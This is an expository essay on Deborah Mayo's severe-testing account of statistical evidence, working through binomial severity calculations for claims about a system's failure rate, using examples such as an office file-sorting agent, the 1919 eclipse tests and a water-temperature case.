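# Severe Testing and Error Statistics: When Test Results Refute a Claim About a Failure Rate

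## What a severe test is, and what it means to refute a claim about a rate

Severe testing is an account of statistical evidence that the American philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has developed since the 1990s. It holds that data support a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that would probably have shown it to be false if it were. Mayo uses the name error statistics for the wider approach, both methods and philosophy, in which an inference depends on how often the procedure that produced the data would lead to a given mistake. These frequencies are the procedure's error probabilities. A failure rate is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated population of uses, ends in a defined failure. Ordinary refutation does not work for claims about such a rate, which is why an account like Mayo's is useful.

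Suppose a manufacturer says that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and a customer sees it fail. The failure doesn't logically refute the claim, because the claim allows failures. If the claim means that each use has at most a 0.001 chance of failing, it even allows fifty failures in a row, though they would be extremely improbable. Likewise, a thousand uses without a failure are logically consistent with any failure rate below 100%. Only a claim like "it never fails" can be refuted by a single failure, as "all swans are white" is refuted by one black swan. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (Genin, 2022) makes the general point that random samples are logically consistent with all the hypotheses under consideration, and are merely more probable under some than under others.

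People still reject claims about rates, often with good reason. Ian Hacking observes in *Statistical tests* (2016) that evidence can justify rejecting a statistical hypothesis without entailing that it is false. The hard part is saying how the evidence must relate to the hypothesis to justify rejecting it.

### Popper's demand, and what he could not supply

Karl Popper held that science advances by conjecture and attempted refutation, and that observations support a theory only if they come from severe tests of it. He knew that observations cannot strictly falsify probability statements, so he proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable events as ruled out. He was uneasy about this solution and asked where the "high improbability" was supposed to begin.

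Wherever one draws that line, improbability alone is not enough to refute a claim. If a system really does fail at a rate of 0.001, the probability that its only failure in 1,000 trials comes on trial 417 is about one in 2,700. Yet nobody would count that record against the claimed rate, since one failure in 1,000 is just what the claim leads one to expect. Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, makes the same objection in general form, arguing that any outcome described in enough detail is very improbable, even under a true hypothesis.

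Popper's further requirement has lasted better. *Comment on Falsification* (2012) quotes his remark that a few stray observations against a theory will hardly lead anyone to reject it. Scientists count the theory as falsified only once they have found a reproducible effect that refutes it, and have proposed and corroborated a low-level hypothesis describing that effect, which Popper called a falsifying hypothesis. So refuting one statistical claim means establishing another. For the manufacturer's system, the falsifying hypothesis is "the rate is above 0.001", and someone has to test that too.

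Popper did not adequately explain what makes a test severe. Mayo (2006), in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, says that Popper's working conditions were that the hypothesis fits the data and that no existing rival predicts them. A hypothesis can meet both conditions with almost no scrutiny, for example if it is the first anyone has proposed. A severe test should have a low probability of producing so good a fit if the hypothesis is false, where "false" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Popper also rejected induction, so he could not say that a method of testing was reliable.

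The difficulty is much smaller within a statistical model. If the failure rate is the only unknown, the alternative to "at most 0.001" is every rate above 0.001, and we can calculate the probability of any result under each of those rates.

### Fisher's question and Neyman and Pearson's two errors

Suppose a tester runs n trials, each trial fails with the same probability p, and the outcome of one has no effect on another. Call the number of failures K. The probability of exactly k failures is

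Pr(K = k; p) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k failures among n trials. This is the binomial model. The semicolon marks p as a fixed, unknown number, and not as something with a probability of its own. For a given p, the full set of these probabilities, from no failures up to n, is the sampling distribution of K. It describes how the count would vary if one could repeat the whole test many times. Real trials may well break the model's assumptions, in which case its numbers mislead.

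The test hypothesis, which many textbooks call the null hypothesis, is the claim being tested. Here it is H0: p ≤ p0, with p0 = 0.001. The statistician R. A. Fisher used the p-value to measure how surprising the result would be if the test hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, at p = p0, of at least as many failures as the tester saw, or Pr(K ≥ k; p0). Because it covers "at least as many" failures, it ranks results by how badly they fit the claim, and the incidental detail of trial 417 doesn't affect it.

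If the claimed failure rate is 1 in 1,000, one failure in 1,000 trials has a p-value of 0.63, because a system with exactly that rate would fail at least once in 1,000 trials about 63% of the time. One failure in a single trial has a p-value of 0.001. We can therefore infer very little about a system's failure rate from the fact that it failed once unless we also know how many times it ran.

Mayo illustrates the reasoning with Fisher's best-known subject, Muriel Bristol-Roach, who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. The model is the same, with correct answers in place of failures and a test hypothesis of pure guessing, p = 0.5. Had she got 9 cups right out of 16, the p-value would have been 0.4, and nobody should have been impressed. (In the event she got every cup right.)

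Fisher did not think one small p-value settled anything. He asked for "not an isolated record, but a reliable method of procedure", which is close to Popper's idea of a reproducible effect. A single use that happens to end in failure is an isolated record, whatever its p-value.

Fisher's tests were based only on what to expect if the test hypothesis, H0, was true. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson added an explicit alternative, H1: p > p0, which together with H0 covers every possible rate. This let them define a second kind of mistake, failing to reject H0 when H1 is true. Suppose the tester fixes a significance threshold of 0.05 in advance and rejects H0 if the p-value is below it. With 1,000 trials and p0 = 0.001, the tester rejects H0 if there are four or more failures.

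A false rejection, or Type I error, happens when the tester rejects H0 although it is true. Under this rule its probability is at most 0.019. A missed detection, or Type II error, happens when the true rate is some p1 above p0 and the tester fails to reject H0. The difference between p1 and p0 is the discrepancy. The power of the test at p1 is the probability that the tester rejects H0 when the true rate is p1, and it increases with the discrepancy. Under this rule, the power is 0.14 at a true rate of 0.002, 0.74 at 0.005 and 0.99 at 0.01.

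The second error, failing to reject a false hypothesis, matters because keeping false rejections rare does not by itself make a test useful. Mayo recounts that Neyman wrote to Pearson in 1931 about a test he had found that would reject the true hypothesis more often than some of the false ones.

The alternative hypothesis also helps with a complaint that Neyman had about Fisher. As Genin reports it, many events are improbable under a given hypothesis, and testers who pick different ones as the refuting event may reach opposite verdicts. Neyman and Pearson chose the event that is most probable if the hypothesis is false. In general, no single event is best against every alternative, but there is one when the claim is that a rate in the binomial model is no higher than some value. Rejecting that claim at high counts gives the most power against every higher rate, for a given chance of false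 rejection. The choice of threshold is still a convention.

### The two conditions

All this describes how a procedure behaves. It does not yet tell anyone what a particular result is evidence for, and that is the gap Mayo set out to fill. According to Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, a hypothesis H passes a severe test with data x if it meets two conditions:

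- S-1: x agrees with H.
- S-2: with very high probability, the test would have produced a result that agrees less well with H than x does, if H were false.

The probability in S-2 is the severity with which H passes. Its short notation is SEV(claim), but the full notation has three arguments because severity depends on the test, the result and the claim together. Neither a test nor a hypothesis has a severity on its own. For example, 1,000 trials with two failures can be a severe test of "the rate is below 1 in 100" but a weak test of "the rate is below 1 in 500".

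What counts as agreeing less well also depends on the claim. Worse agreement means more failures if the claim is that the rate is low, and fewer if the claim is that the rate is high. A common misreading of severity starts with overlooking this.

Mayo states the principle in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, agreement between data and a claim is no evidence for the claim if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement and had little or no ability to find flaws. Mayo calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". One example is a set of cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, for which more than 100 patients signed up. The trials relied on a model, by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, meant to predict how a patient would respond to different chemotherapies. The normal check on such a model is to hold back part of the data while building it, then see whether the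 model predicts that part. A student on the project objected that the team had removed more than half of the samples and kept only those that fitted best. When Baggerly and Coombes, two researchers at another cancer centre, kept the held-back data separate from the rest, the predictions were no better than chance. The team's method would have produced agreement whether or not the model worked.

Under the strong form, a result is evidence for a claim if the test was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim and found few or none. In Mayo's example, she weighs herself on three scales before a trip to Britain. The scales give nearly identical readings, and all show the extra three pounds when she picks up three one-pound books. When she returns, all three show that she has gained four to five pounds, while the books weigh the same as before. She concludes that she has gained weight, because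 otherwise the scales would have to be accurate for objects of known weight but all wrong in the same direction only for her.

The weak form is hard to reject. The strong form goes further by treating a good search that found nothing as evidence that nothing is there, so the inference depends on how good the search was. A reader who accepts only the weak form can still use most of the account, as Mayo says, since much of its practical value lies in spotting claims that nobody has really tested.

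### Refuting a claim and clearing it

Summaries of severity often conflate two different requirements. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a paper on the reliability of scientific findings, describes a severe test as one with a high probability of detecting an error if there is one, meaning a low rate of false rejection and high power. It then combines the two into a single ratio, power divided by the false-rejection rate. The paper calls this ratio only "severity-like" and acknowledges that Mayo's concept has more to it. But the ratio still hides the difference between the two requirements, which is the most important distinction for a failure rate.

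Suppose a tester has seen too many failures and wants to know whether this is evidence against H, "the rate is at most 0.001". It is good evidence only if H would probably have survived the test if it were true. If a system that satisfies H would often fail the test, a failure is little evidence against H. Passing the test is good evidence for H only if H would probably have failed if it were false. A pass is little evidence when a system with a higher failure rate would usually pass too.

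The first requirement is about what happens when the rate is as low as promised, and the second is about what happens when it is higher. These are different error probabilities, and a test can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, two tests can both have a ratio of 50, one with power 0.95 against some rate that matters and a false-rejection rate of 0.019, and the other with power 0.05 against the same rate and a false-rejection rate of 0.001. A rejection from the second test is good evidence that the true rate is above the promised one, because a system as good as promised would have passed 999 times in 1,000. But a non-rejection from it is close to worthless, because a system with the worrying rate would have passed 95 times in 100. Anyone who wants to declare the system safe needs to know how much a non-rejection is worth, and the ratio doesn't show that.

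Refuting a claim and passing one severely fall under one concept because refuting H means passing its denial severely. The denial, "the rate is above 0.001", is false when H is true, and results with fewer failures agree less well with it. When the denial replaces H in S-2, the requirement becomes that, if the rate were at most 0.001, there would very probably have been fewer failures than the tester saw. This is the same as the first requirement, and the probability in question is one minus the p-value. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, describes this step as swapping out the claim to be inferred, so that a single notion of severity covers both rejecting and failing to reject.

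By the 1950s, Neyman had warned against treating a hypothesis as confirmed merely because a reliable test has failed to reject it. In little-read papers that Mayo and Spanos found, he calls this "a little rash". He wanted to check the test's power first, and gave 0.95 as an example of a power that would make a difference. Severity follows the same reasoning but uses the actual result, whereas power uses only the cut-off. The two are easy to confuse. In The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, a review of Mayo's 1996 book, the reviewer admits to having once equated them and thanks Mayo for the correction.

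Some claims can fail a severe test but never pass one. Genin points out that the hypothesis that a coin is exactly fair cannot pass severely, because a very slightly biased coin could have produced any sequence of tosses that looks fair. Tosses can still refute it, and it is a textbook example of a falsifiable hypothesis, so Genin does not equate being falsifiable with being severely testable. That seems right, and it does not undermine the account of severe testing. With enough heads, "the coin is biased" passes severely, which refutes exact fairness.

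The manufacturer's claim is better placed to pass a severe test because it covers a range of rates rather than a single rate. If 5,000 trials produce no failures, "at most 0.001" passes with a severity of about 0.99, since at least one failure would have been almost certain at any higher rate. A result close to the promised rate is not enough for the claim to pass severely. One failure in 1,000 trials agrees with the claim, but the claim passes with a severity of only 0.26. With the same result, the weaker claim "at most 0.005" passes with a severity of 0.96.

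### Well probed, probable, and rarely wrong

Severity is a probability, but not the probability that the claim is true, though it is easy to misread it that way. Assigning a probability to a hypothesis requires prior probabilities for it and all its rivals, and Neyman and Pearson designed their tests to avoid needing them. A severity of 0.99 does not mean that a claim has a probability of 0.99, just as a p-value of 0.01 does not mean that the test hypothesis has a probability of 0.01.

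A claim can be probable without having been well tested. As Mayo notes, physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed well before anyone regarded it as well tested, around 2012. An engineer may likewise have good reason to expect a low failure rate from a new pump because ten earlier models had low rates. Ten trials of the new pump add very little to that expectation, and they are a very poor test of the claim that its failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. It can be sensible to ask both how probable the claim is and how well these trials tested it. However, people disagree about whether the second question is relevant once the data are in. Those who accept the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence lies in how probable rival hypotheses make the data, say it is not.

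Neyman often wrote as if a low error rate were the whole point of a test. He preferred to speak of "inductive behavior", meaning rules for acting that would seldom lead one astray over many uses. Mayo and Spanos separate this from their own view with the example of a student who scores so high on a challenging exam that it would be extraordinary for someone who had not mastered most of the material to do as well. One reason to infer that she has mastered it is that people who always draw this conclusion from such scores will rarely be wrong. The severity reason is that the score is evidence about this particular student. Both reasons depend on the fact that weak students hardly ever do so well. But a teacher who has to make a decision about her needs to know whether she has mastered the material, and the policy's success rate matters only because it shows that the exam can tell strong students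 from weak ones.

A low error rate can also come from a procedure that cannot distinguish true claims from false ones. A tester who ignores the data and rejects claims at random, one time in a hundred, will reject a true claim only one time in a hundred. Mayo therefore treats good long-run performance as necessary but not sufficient for severity.

A review of the 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disputes even the claim that long-run performance is necessary. It cites Mayo's earlier discussion of an example from Hacking, in which two microscopes built on independent branches of physics show the same structure in a cell. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both instruments produced the same artefact, and Mayo argued that the inference to a real structure does not depend on how often such agreements have occurred. The reviewer asks how long-run performance can be a requirement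 anywhere if frequency does not matter in this case.

Part of the answer is that an error probability describes what a procedure would do over repetitions, which may be purely hypothetical, rather than counting past cases. The reviewer has a point about the microscopes, where this remains rather loose because nobody has said exactly what would be repeated. In the binomial model for a failure rate, a repetition is another n trials, run in the same way on the same population of uses, with the same chance of failure in each trial.

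## Wording the claim so that a test can count against it

No test result can refute "the system is safe" until someone decides what would make it false. The usual way is to replace it with a claim about a failure rate, which requires specifying what counts as a failure, what counts as one trial, which population of uses the rate refers to, and the highest tolerable rate. Suppose the manufacturer's system is an AI agent that sorts and edits files for office staff. A testable version of the claim is "when staff at this company give the agent a task, the chance that it deletes or overwrites a file outside that task is at most 1 in 1,000". A test can count against this claim by producing evidence that the chance is higher.

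### Four choices to make before testing

The definition of a failure has to cover awkward cases in advance, such as when the agent deletes a file and restores it a minute later, or deletes the wrong file after an ambiguous instruction. Testers who leave such cases until they have seen the results can explain nearly all of them away, for instance by blaming the user for every lost file, and running more trials won't help. Popper made a similar complaint about Alfred Adler's psychology, whose followers could attribute a man's behavior to feelings of inferiority whether or not he jumped into the water to save a child. Mayo (2018), in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification*, points out that this latitude can lie anywhere in an inquiry, including its rules for interpreting results, and that statistical methods cannot fix it.

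The failure rate can change greatly depending on what counts as one trial. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to complete a task, and each step has a 0.001 chance of failure regardless of the others. About 1 task in 25 then goes wrong, so the claim that the failure rate is "at most 1 in 1,000" is true only if a trial is a single step rather than a whole task.

The population matters just as much. Imagine that the agent fails in 1 in 10,000 tasks on private folders but 1 in 50 on shared ones. If shared folders make up 2% of the work, the overall rate is about 1 in 2,000, and the claim is true. In an office where they make up 20%, the rate is about 1 in 245 and the claim is false, although nothing about the agent has changed. (Whether the trials resemble the chosen population is a separate matter.)

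The highest tolerable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure does and how often people use the system, so statistics cannot determine it. At 20,000 tasks a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 20 failures a month. A claim that allows too high a rate can still pass with high severity. For example, the useless claim "at most 99% of tasks fail" passes with a severity of 0.99 after a single task without a failure.

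### Covering every possible rate

The claim and its denial must together cover every rate from 0 to 1. An example about swans shows what goes wrong otherwise. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), who are critics of Mayo's account, consider the claim that 90% of all swans are white. If the only rival is "all swans are black", a single white swan is enough to decide between the two. If the rival is "fewer than 80% of swans are white", one white swan is fairly uninformative, and telling the hypotheses apart takes a large sample. They conclude that severity should be relative, with a claim tested against its most plausible and best-tested competitors.

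Mayo, replying in 2025, draws a different lesson: one white swan refutes "all swans are black" but does hardly anything to rule out the other ways in which "90% are white" could be false. If 30 out of 100 sampled swans were white, that would be overwhelming evidence against "90% are white", yet the claim would still do infinitely better than "all swans are black", which makes the sample impossible. Mayo calls it the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism to take data as good evidence for a hypothesis because some rival does much worse, when the two don't cover all the possibilities. One white swan passes "at least 90% are white" with a severity of only 0.1, because the tester would still draw a white swan about nine times in ten if the true figure were just under 90%.

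Van Dongen and colleagues do not recommend stopping at one swan, and in the second half of their example they make much the same point as Mayo does in reply. Their disagreement with Mayo is over whether a claim must be tested against its whole denial or only against named rivals. For a failure rate, I see no good reason to test only against named rivals, since the denial of "at most 0.001" is every higher rate.

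The parallel mistake is easy to make when a new system replaces a bad one. Suppose the old agent failed in half of its tasks, and the new one completes ten tasks without a failure. That result is about 1,000 times more probable if the new agent's failure rate is 0.001 than if it is 0.5. It would still be wrong to infer that the rate is 0.001, because an agent that fails in 1 task in 100 would also complete ten tasks without a failure about 90% of the time. The claim that the rate is at most 0.001 passes with a severity of only 0.01, while the claim that the new agent fails less than half the time passes with a severity of 0.999.

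A less obvious version leaves a gap between the two hypotheses. A tester might set "at most 1 in 1,000" against "at least 1 in 100", run 500 tasks without a failure and rule out the second hypothesis. "Below 1 in 100" then passes with a severity of 0.99, but "at most 1 in 1,000" passes with only 0.39. The tester has learned little about rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

Mayo notes that a claim and its denial cover every possibility only within the statistical model. Any broader conclusion drawn from the rate needs separate checks.

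### From the rate to the larger claim

The psychologist Paul Meehl warned about such larger conclusions in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967). His example is the hypothesis that boys and girls do not differ in average IQ. A test can show how often a difference as large as the observed one would turn up if this purely statistical hypothesis were true, but researchers usually want support for a theory about why the groups differ. Meehl argued that two groups are almost never exactly equal, so a big enough study will nearly always find a difference, whether or not the theory is any good. In physics, the theory itself typically predicts a number, so better measurements make the test harder for the theory to pass.

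Meehl later called the habit of supporting theories merely by refuting null hypotheses "basically unsound, poor scientific strategy". Mayo agrees that the habit is unsound but thinks Meehl was wrong to blame Fisher, who never allowed that inference. Rejecting a test hypothesis may establish a statistical effect. Supporting a research claim also requires showing that the test would not regularly have rejected its hypothesis if the research claim were false.

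Fisher's fertiliser trials come close to meeting that condition. If a fertiliser does nothing, a well-run controlled trial will rarely show a higher yield, so a higher yield is good evidence that the fertiliser works. Mayo contrasts this with a disputed series of psychology experiments in which people unscrambled soap-related words and then judged immoral acts less harshly. The researchers took this to show that feeling clean softens moral judgement. Even with faultless statistics, they would have needed evidence that unscrambling those words makes people feel clean. Mayo accepts that experiments in artificial settings can still be informative. Harlow's laboratory monkeys preferred a cuddly dummy mother to a wire one that supplied food, and she agrees that this taught us something about monkeys in general.

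As with Meehl's physical theory, more trials make it harder for the claim about the agent's failure rate to pass if it is false. The claim "safe in use" does not benefit in the same way, because more tasks of the same kind improve the estimate of the failure rate on those tasks but don't expose dangers that only other kinds of task could reveal.

### Four kinds of mistake

Mayo's way of handling a large question is to break it into smaller ones, each about a specific mistake that a test could expose. Mayo names four main kinds, to which I have added examples for a failure rate:

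- **Taking chance variation for a real effect.** Three failures in 1,000 tasks may look like a broken promise, but an agent with a rate of exactly 0.001 will fail at least that often about 8% of the time.
- **Inferring an effect of the wrong size.** Evidence that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 is not yet evidence that it is above 1 in 100.
- **Relying on a model whose assumptions are false.** A thousand near-copies of one task are not a thousand independent trials.
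- **Linking the measurement to the wrong claim.** Few lost files in a test may be a poor guide to safety in an office, where the agent might instead send a confidential file to the wrong person.

Mayo's (1996) version of the list, in *Learning from Error*, includes mistakes about causes, which the newer version replaces with mistakes in linking measurements to larger claims. Mayo and Spanos, in *The Error-Statistical Philosophy*, list six overlapping kinds, including both of these. I don't think the number matters much, particularly as Mayo says that the linking mistake would itself split into a great many. The list is useful because each kind of mistake calls for a different check, and a good result on one check does not make up for skipping another.

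### The eclipse tests as piecemeal probes

Mayo's main example of the piecemeal approach is the test of Einstein's general theory of relativity during the solar eclipse of 1919. The theory predicts that the sun's gravity deflects starlight by 1.75 arcseconds at the sun's edge (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newton's law of gravity predicts a deflection of 0.87 arcseconds if light has mass. Mayo (2018) separates three questions that people often treat as one: whether there is a deflection of about the size Einstein predicted, whether the sun's gravity causes it, and whether general relativity is right about gravity as a whole.

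Only the first is mainly statistical. Mayo frames it as a test of "the deflection is at most 0.87" arcseconds against "it is more than 0.87", so that the two claims cover every possible value instead of comparing only Newton's number with Einstein's. The expedition to Sobral in Brazil estimated 1.98, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error in the estimate) of 0.18. The expedition to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa, estimated 1.61, with a standard error of 0.45. These estimates are about 6.2 and 1.6 standard errors above Newton's value, so Sobral's result was much stronger evidence. To check that the apparatus had not caused the shift, the astronomers photographed a different field of stars at the same altitude and found no appreciable shift.

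The second question took further work, because defenders of Newton proposed other causes. One was that the sun's outer atmosphere, the corona, had bent the light. The corona's effect would have been far too small, and a corona dense enough to produce the observed deflection would have made comets passing near the sun explode. Other proposals failed in similar ways. Mayo does not object to these attempts to rescue Newton, because each proposal faced a test that it would probably have failed if it were false.

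The philosopher John Earman objected that physicists in 1919 could not be confident that no unexplored theory of gravity predicted the same deflection of starlight as general relativity. Mayo agrees, and says an account of evidence should forbid the conclusion that general relativity as a whole had passed a severe test. The eclipse results supported one small piece of the theory, and even now scientists accept only the parts that have passed severe tests.

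### Can severity reach the larger claim?

John Roberts raises a deeper problem in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*. Severity requires that a theory would probably have done worse on a test if it were false in any way. But for every test that Newton's theory passed, general relativity predicts the same result within the precision then available. So none of those tests was severe, even though nobody had yet thought of general relativity. Roberts extends the argument to any theory that scientists have tested only in one region of space and time. A rival could agree with the theory there and differ elsewhere, and if that rival were true, the theory would still have passed all its tests.

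Roberts doubts that the piecemeal reply avoids this problem. Even to claim that the sun's edge deflected light by 1.75 arcseconds on the day of the eclipse, scientists must assume that nothing else along the light's path, such as a dust cloud acting as a lens, bent it. If that assumption needs its own severe test, they must rule out every possible mechanism at every point on the path. If it only has to be true, they may have no good reason to believe that their test was severe. They are left with a claim about where certain stars appeared on certain photographic plates, and testing that claim hardly tests general relativity.

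I think Roberts is right about whole theories but too pessimistic about their parts. Mayo had already argued that an objection needs specific grounds for thinking such mistakes occur and go unnoticed, not just the logical possibility of one. Good design can also deal with causes that nobody has listed. For example, randomisation lets them act equally on both groups in a trial. And a dust cloud in the way in May 1919 cannot explain why astronomers using radio waves found the deflection again decades later. Still, in 1919 the inference rested on an assumption that nobody had severely tested.

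Roberts proposes to accept this and treat severity as relative to stated assumptions. To keep people from picking convenient assumptions, he would give weight only to tests whose assumptions allow the same quantity to be measured in several independent ways, because conflicting measurements would show that an assumption is wrong. This seems to me a compatible improvement to the idea of severity, at least for failure rates. A company could estimate its agent's failure rate from staged tasks and again from an audit of real ones, and a large disagreement would show that at least one of its assumptions was false.

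"Safe in use" has the same problem as a high-level theory. It covers every future task, every user and every kind of harm, and Roberts's recipe applies to it directly. An agent that behaves well on anything resembling the test and badly elsewhere would pass just as easily as a safe one, and more trials of the same kind would not change that. A set of narrower claims, each with its assumptions stated, can pass severely. One might set a limit on the rate of lost files in shared folders, and another on the rate when users give misleading instructions. Calling the agent safe would also require separate evidence that these claims cover the failures that matter.

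Evidence that the agent is unsafe extends more easily from the tested tasks to all its work than evidence that it is safe. Suppose the tested tasks fairly represent a tenth of the work that staff give the agent, and the claim "it fails in more than 5% of these" passes a severe test. Then the agent's overall failure rate is above 0.5%, five times the tolerated limit, however well it does on its other tasks.

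## Calculating severity when failures are seen

A claim such as "it fails in more than 5% of these tasks" passes severely if a system with a rate of 5% or less would very probably have produced fewer failures than were observed. Finding that probability is a short calculation from the number of trials and the number of failures. Repeating it for higher rates shows how large an excess over the promised rate the evidence supports.

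### The water-temperature example

Mayo's standard illustration uses a measurement instead of a count, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. In her blog post *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (Error Statistics, 2025), a water plant has repaired its cooling system after an accident. The system should keep the mean temperature of the discharged water at or below 150 degrees Fahrenheit. Testers take 100 readings at random times. Single readings have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the mean of 100 readings has a standard error of 10/√100, or 1 degree. The testers will reject the claim that the mean temperature is at most 150 degrees if the mean reading is 152 or more, and it is exactly 152.

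If the true mean were 150, the testers would have got a mean reading below 152 about 98% of the time, because 152 is two standard errors higher. If the water were cooler, a mean reading below 152 would be even more probable. Only 150 needs calculating, since it gives the lowest probability. The claim that the true mean is above 150 therefore passes with a severity of about 0.98.

The same reading of 152 gives much less support to stronger claims. It is only one standard error above 151, so "above 151" passes with a severity of 0.84. Severity falls to 0.5 for "above 152" and to 0.16 for "above 153", which Mayo imagines as a full emergency for the ecosystem. Mayo calls inferring "above 153" from this reading "making mountains out of molehills". The inference is poorly supported because water at exactly 153 degrees would give a mean reading higher than 152 about 84% of the time.

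Mayo recommends always reporting at least one claim that the data do not support. She suggests the observed value as a convenient benchmark, which here gives the claim "above 152". She also treats a single result as only an indication, and the testers in her story take another round of measurements before they act.

### The rule for a count of failures

For the claim "the rate exceeds p1", the worst case is a rate of exactly p1, because low counts are even more probable at lower rates. If a tester sees k failures in n trials, then

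SEV(p > p1) = Pr(K < k; p1).

The severity is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 through k − 1 failures at a failure rate of p1. With a single failure, the sum is just the probability of no failures, (1 − p1)^n.

Suppose the manufacturer promises a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 and the tester sees one failure. The claim that the rate is above 1 in 1,000 then passes with a severity of 0.99 if there were 10 trials, 0.90 if there were 100, 0.37 if there were 1,000 and 0.05 if there were 3,000. A system with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would complete 10 trials without a failure 99% of the time, so a failure in such a short test is hard to attribute to bad luck. The same system would fail about three times in 3,000 trials, which is more than the one failure seen. A single failure counts against the promise with a severity of at least 0.95 only if the test had 51 trials or fewer.

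Longer tests need more failures to give the denial the same severity. In 1,000 trials, three failures give it a severity of 0.92 and four give 0.98, so it takes four to reach 0.95. It takes seven in 3,000 trials and 16 in 10,000. These figures assume that the tester fixed the number of trials beforehand and counted every trial. Failures that someone found by searching for them need separate treatment.

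It was once reasonable to ask whether severity works for counts. In *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), the data scientist Corey Yanofsky remarks that, to Yanofsky's knowledge, Mayo had demonstrated the severity function only for the normal model, the bell curve of the temperature example. There the severities happen to equal the probabilities that a Bayesian would assign to the same claims after starting from a standard "reference" prior, so that example cannot show whether severity adds anything to a Bayesian analysis.

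With few failures, a claim's severity and its Bayesian probability can differ a lot. After one failure in 10 trials, the claim that the failure rate is above 10% has a severity of 0.35. A Bayesian who started with a uniform prior over all rates from 0 to 1 would give the same claim a probability of 0.70, mostly because the claim already had a probability of 0.90 before the trials.

### How high a rate the failures show

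Evidence that a promised limit on the failure rate is false may not show how far the true rate exceeds it. The two results below, listed with the severity of several stronger claims, both count strongly against "at most 0.1%".

| Claim about the rate | 4 failures in 1,000 trials | 1 failure in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Above 0.2% | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Above 0.4% | 0.43 | 0.96 |
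| Above 0.5% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Above 1% | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Above 10% | below 0.001 | 0.35 |

It is a mistake to report the observed rate as if the test had established it. Four failures in 1,000 give an observed rate of 0.4%, but the claim "above 0.4%" passes with a severity of only 0.43. One failure in 10 gives an observed rate of 10%, and the claim "above 10%" has an even lower severity. That single failure does support "above 0.5%", which is five times the promised rate and a twentieth of the observed one.

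One failure in 10 trials supports "above 0.5%" much better than four failures in 1,000 do. A system with a rate of 0.5% would usually get through 10 trials without a failure, but it would fail about five times in 1,000 trials, so four failures don't indicate a higher rate. The weakness of the short test is that its result depends on a single event. If that failure turns out to be a logging error, no evidence against the promise remains. Removing one of the four failures from the longer test still leaves a severity of 0.92 for "above 0.1%".

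When a rate is estimated from many observations, the observed rate is close to the rate the data support. Spanos (2024), in *How the Post-Data Severity Converts Testing Results into Evidence*, tests the claim that the chance of a boy is at most 0.5, using the 9,869 births in Cyprus in 1995, of which 5,152 were boys. The observed rate is 0.522, and the claim that the chance is above 0.5156 passes with a severity of 0.9. Records from London in 1668, with 6,073 boys among 11,633 births, support a chance above 0.5152 with the same severity. Spanos argues that comparing these supported values is a better check on whether a finding has replicated than comparing p-values. The same comparison would suit two laboratories that test one system separately.

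The direction of the claim is easy to get wrong. At one point Spanos restates the Cyprus result as evidence that the rate is *at most* 0.5156. That claim passes with a severity of only about 0.1, because the opposite claim, that the rate is greater than 0.5156, passes with 0.9.

### Whether the promised rate should matter

Van Dongen and colleagues object to the temperature example because the severity of "above 153" does not depend on 150 being the normal temperature. If the normal temperature were 100 degrees, a mean reading of 152 would be alarming, yet "above 153" would still have a severity of 0.16. They think this goes against any intuition one might have about severity.

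Mayo replies that the testers do not ignore the normal temperature, because they also report how far the reading lies above it. If the normal temperature were 100, a reading 50 standard errors higher would make them suspect the thermometers. She adds that, as with the swans, refuting a rival claim such as "the mean is 100" is no evidence that the mean is above 153.

The critics are right that the promised rate p0 does not appear in Pr(K < k; p1) unless p1 equals it, but this is not clearly a fault. Spanos presents it as a strength and reruns the Cyprus test with a different test hypothesis, that the chance of a boy is at most 18/35, or about 0.514. The p-value rises from 0.000006 to 0.062, so a tester with a threshold of 0.01 now fails to reject. The severity of the claim that the chance is above 0.5156, or of any other such claim, stays the same.

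How severely a test has probed a claim about a failure rate should not depend on the limit someone has set for that rate. Suppose a manufacturer promises a rate of 1 in 1,000, a regulator tolerates 1 in 500, and both see the same four failures in 1,000 trials. They may disagree about what to do, but the severity for the claim that the rate is above 0.3% is 0.65 for both. The promised rate matters because it determines which claims are worth asking about.

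### "Fewer than observed", and why the wording matters

An exact tie between temperature readings has probability zero, so the chance of a reading "below 152" is the same as the chance of one "at most 152". The distinction matters for counts, which often tie. When 100 trials produce one failure against a promised failure rate of 0.1%, the probability of fewer failures at that rate is 0.90, while the probability of at most one is 0.995. Using the second figure makes moderate evidence look almost conclusive.

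"Fewer than observed" is the correct wording under condition S-2, which counts only results that agree *less well* with the claim than the observed one. Another single failure would agree exactly as well. This wording also keeps the severity of the denial equal to one minus the p-value. Under the other wording, 100 trials without any failure would give "above 0.1%" a severity of 0.90, which is absurd.

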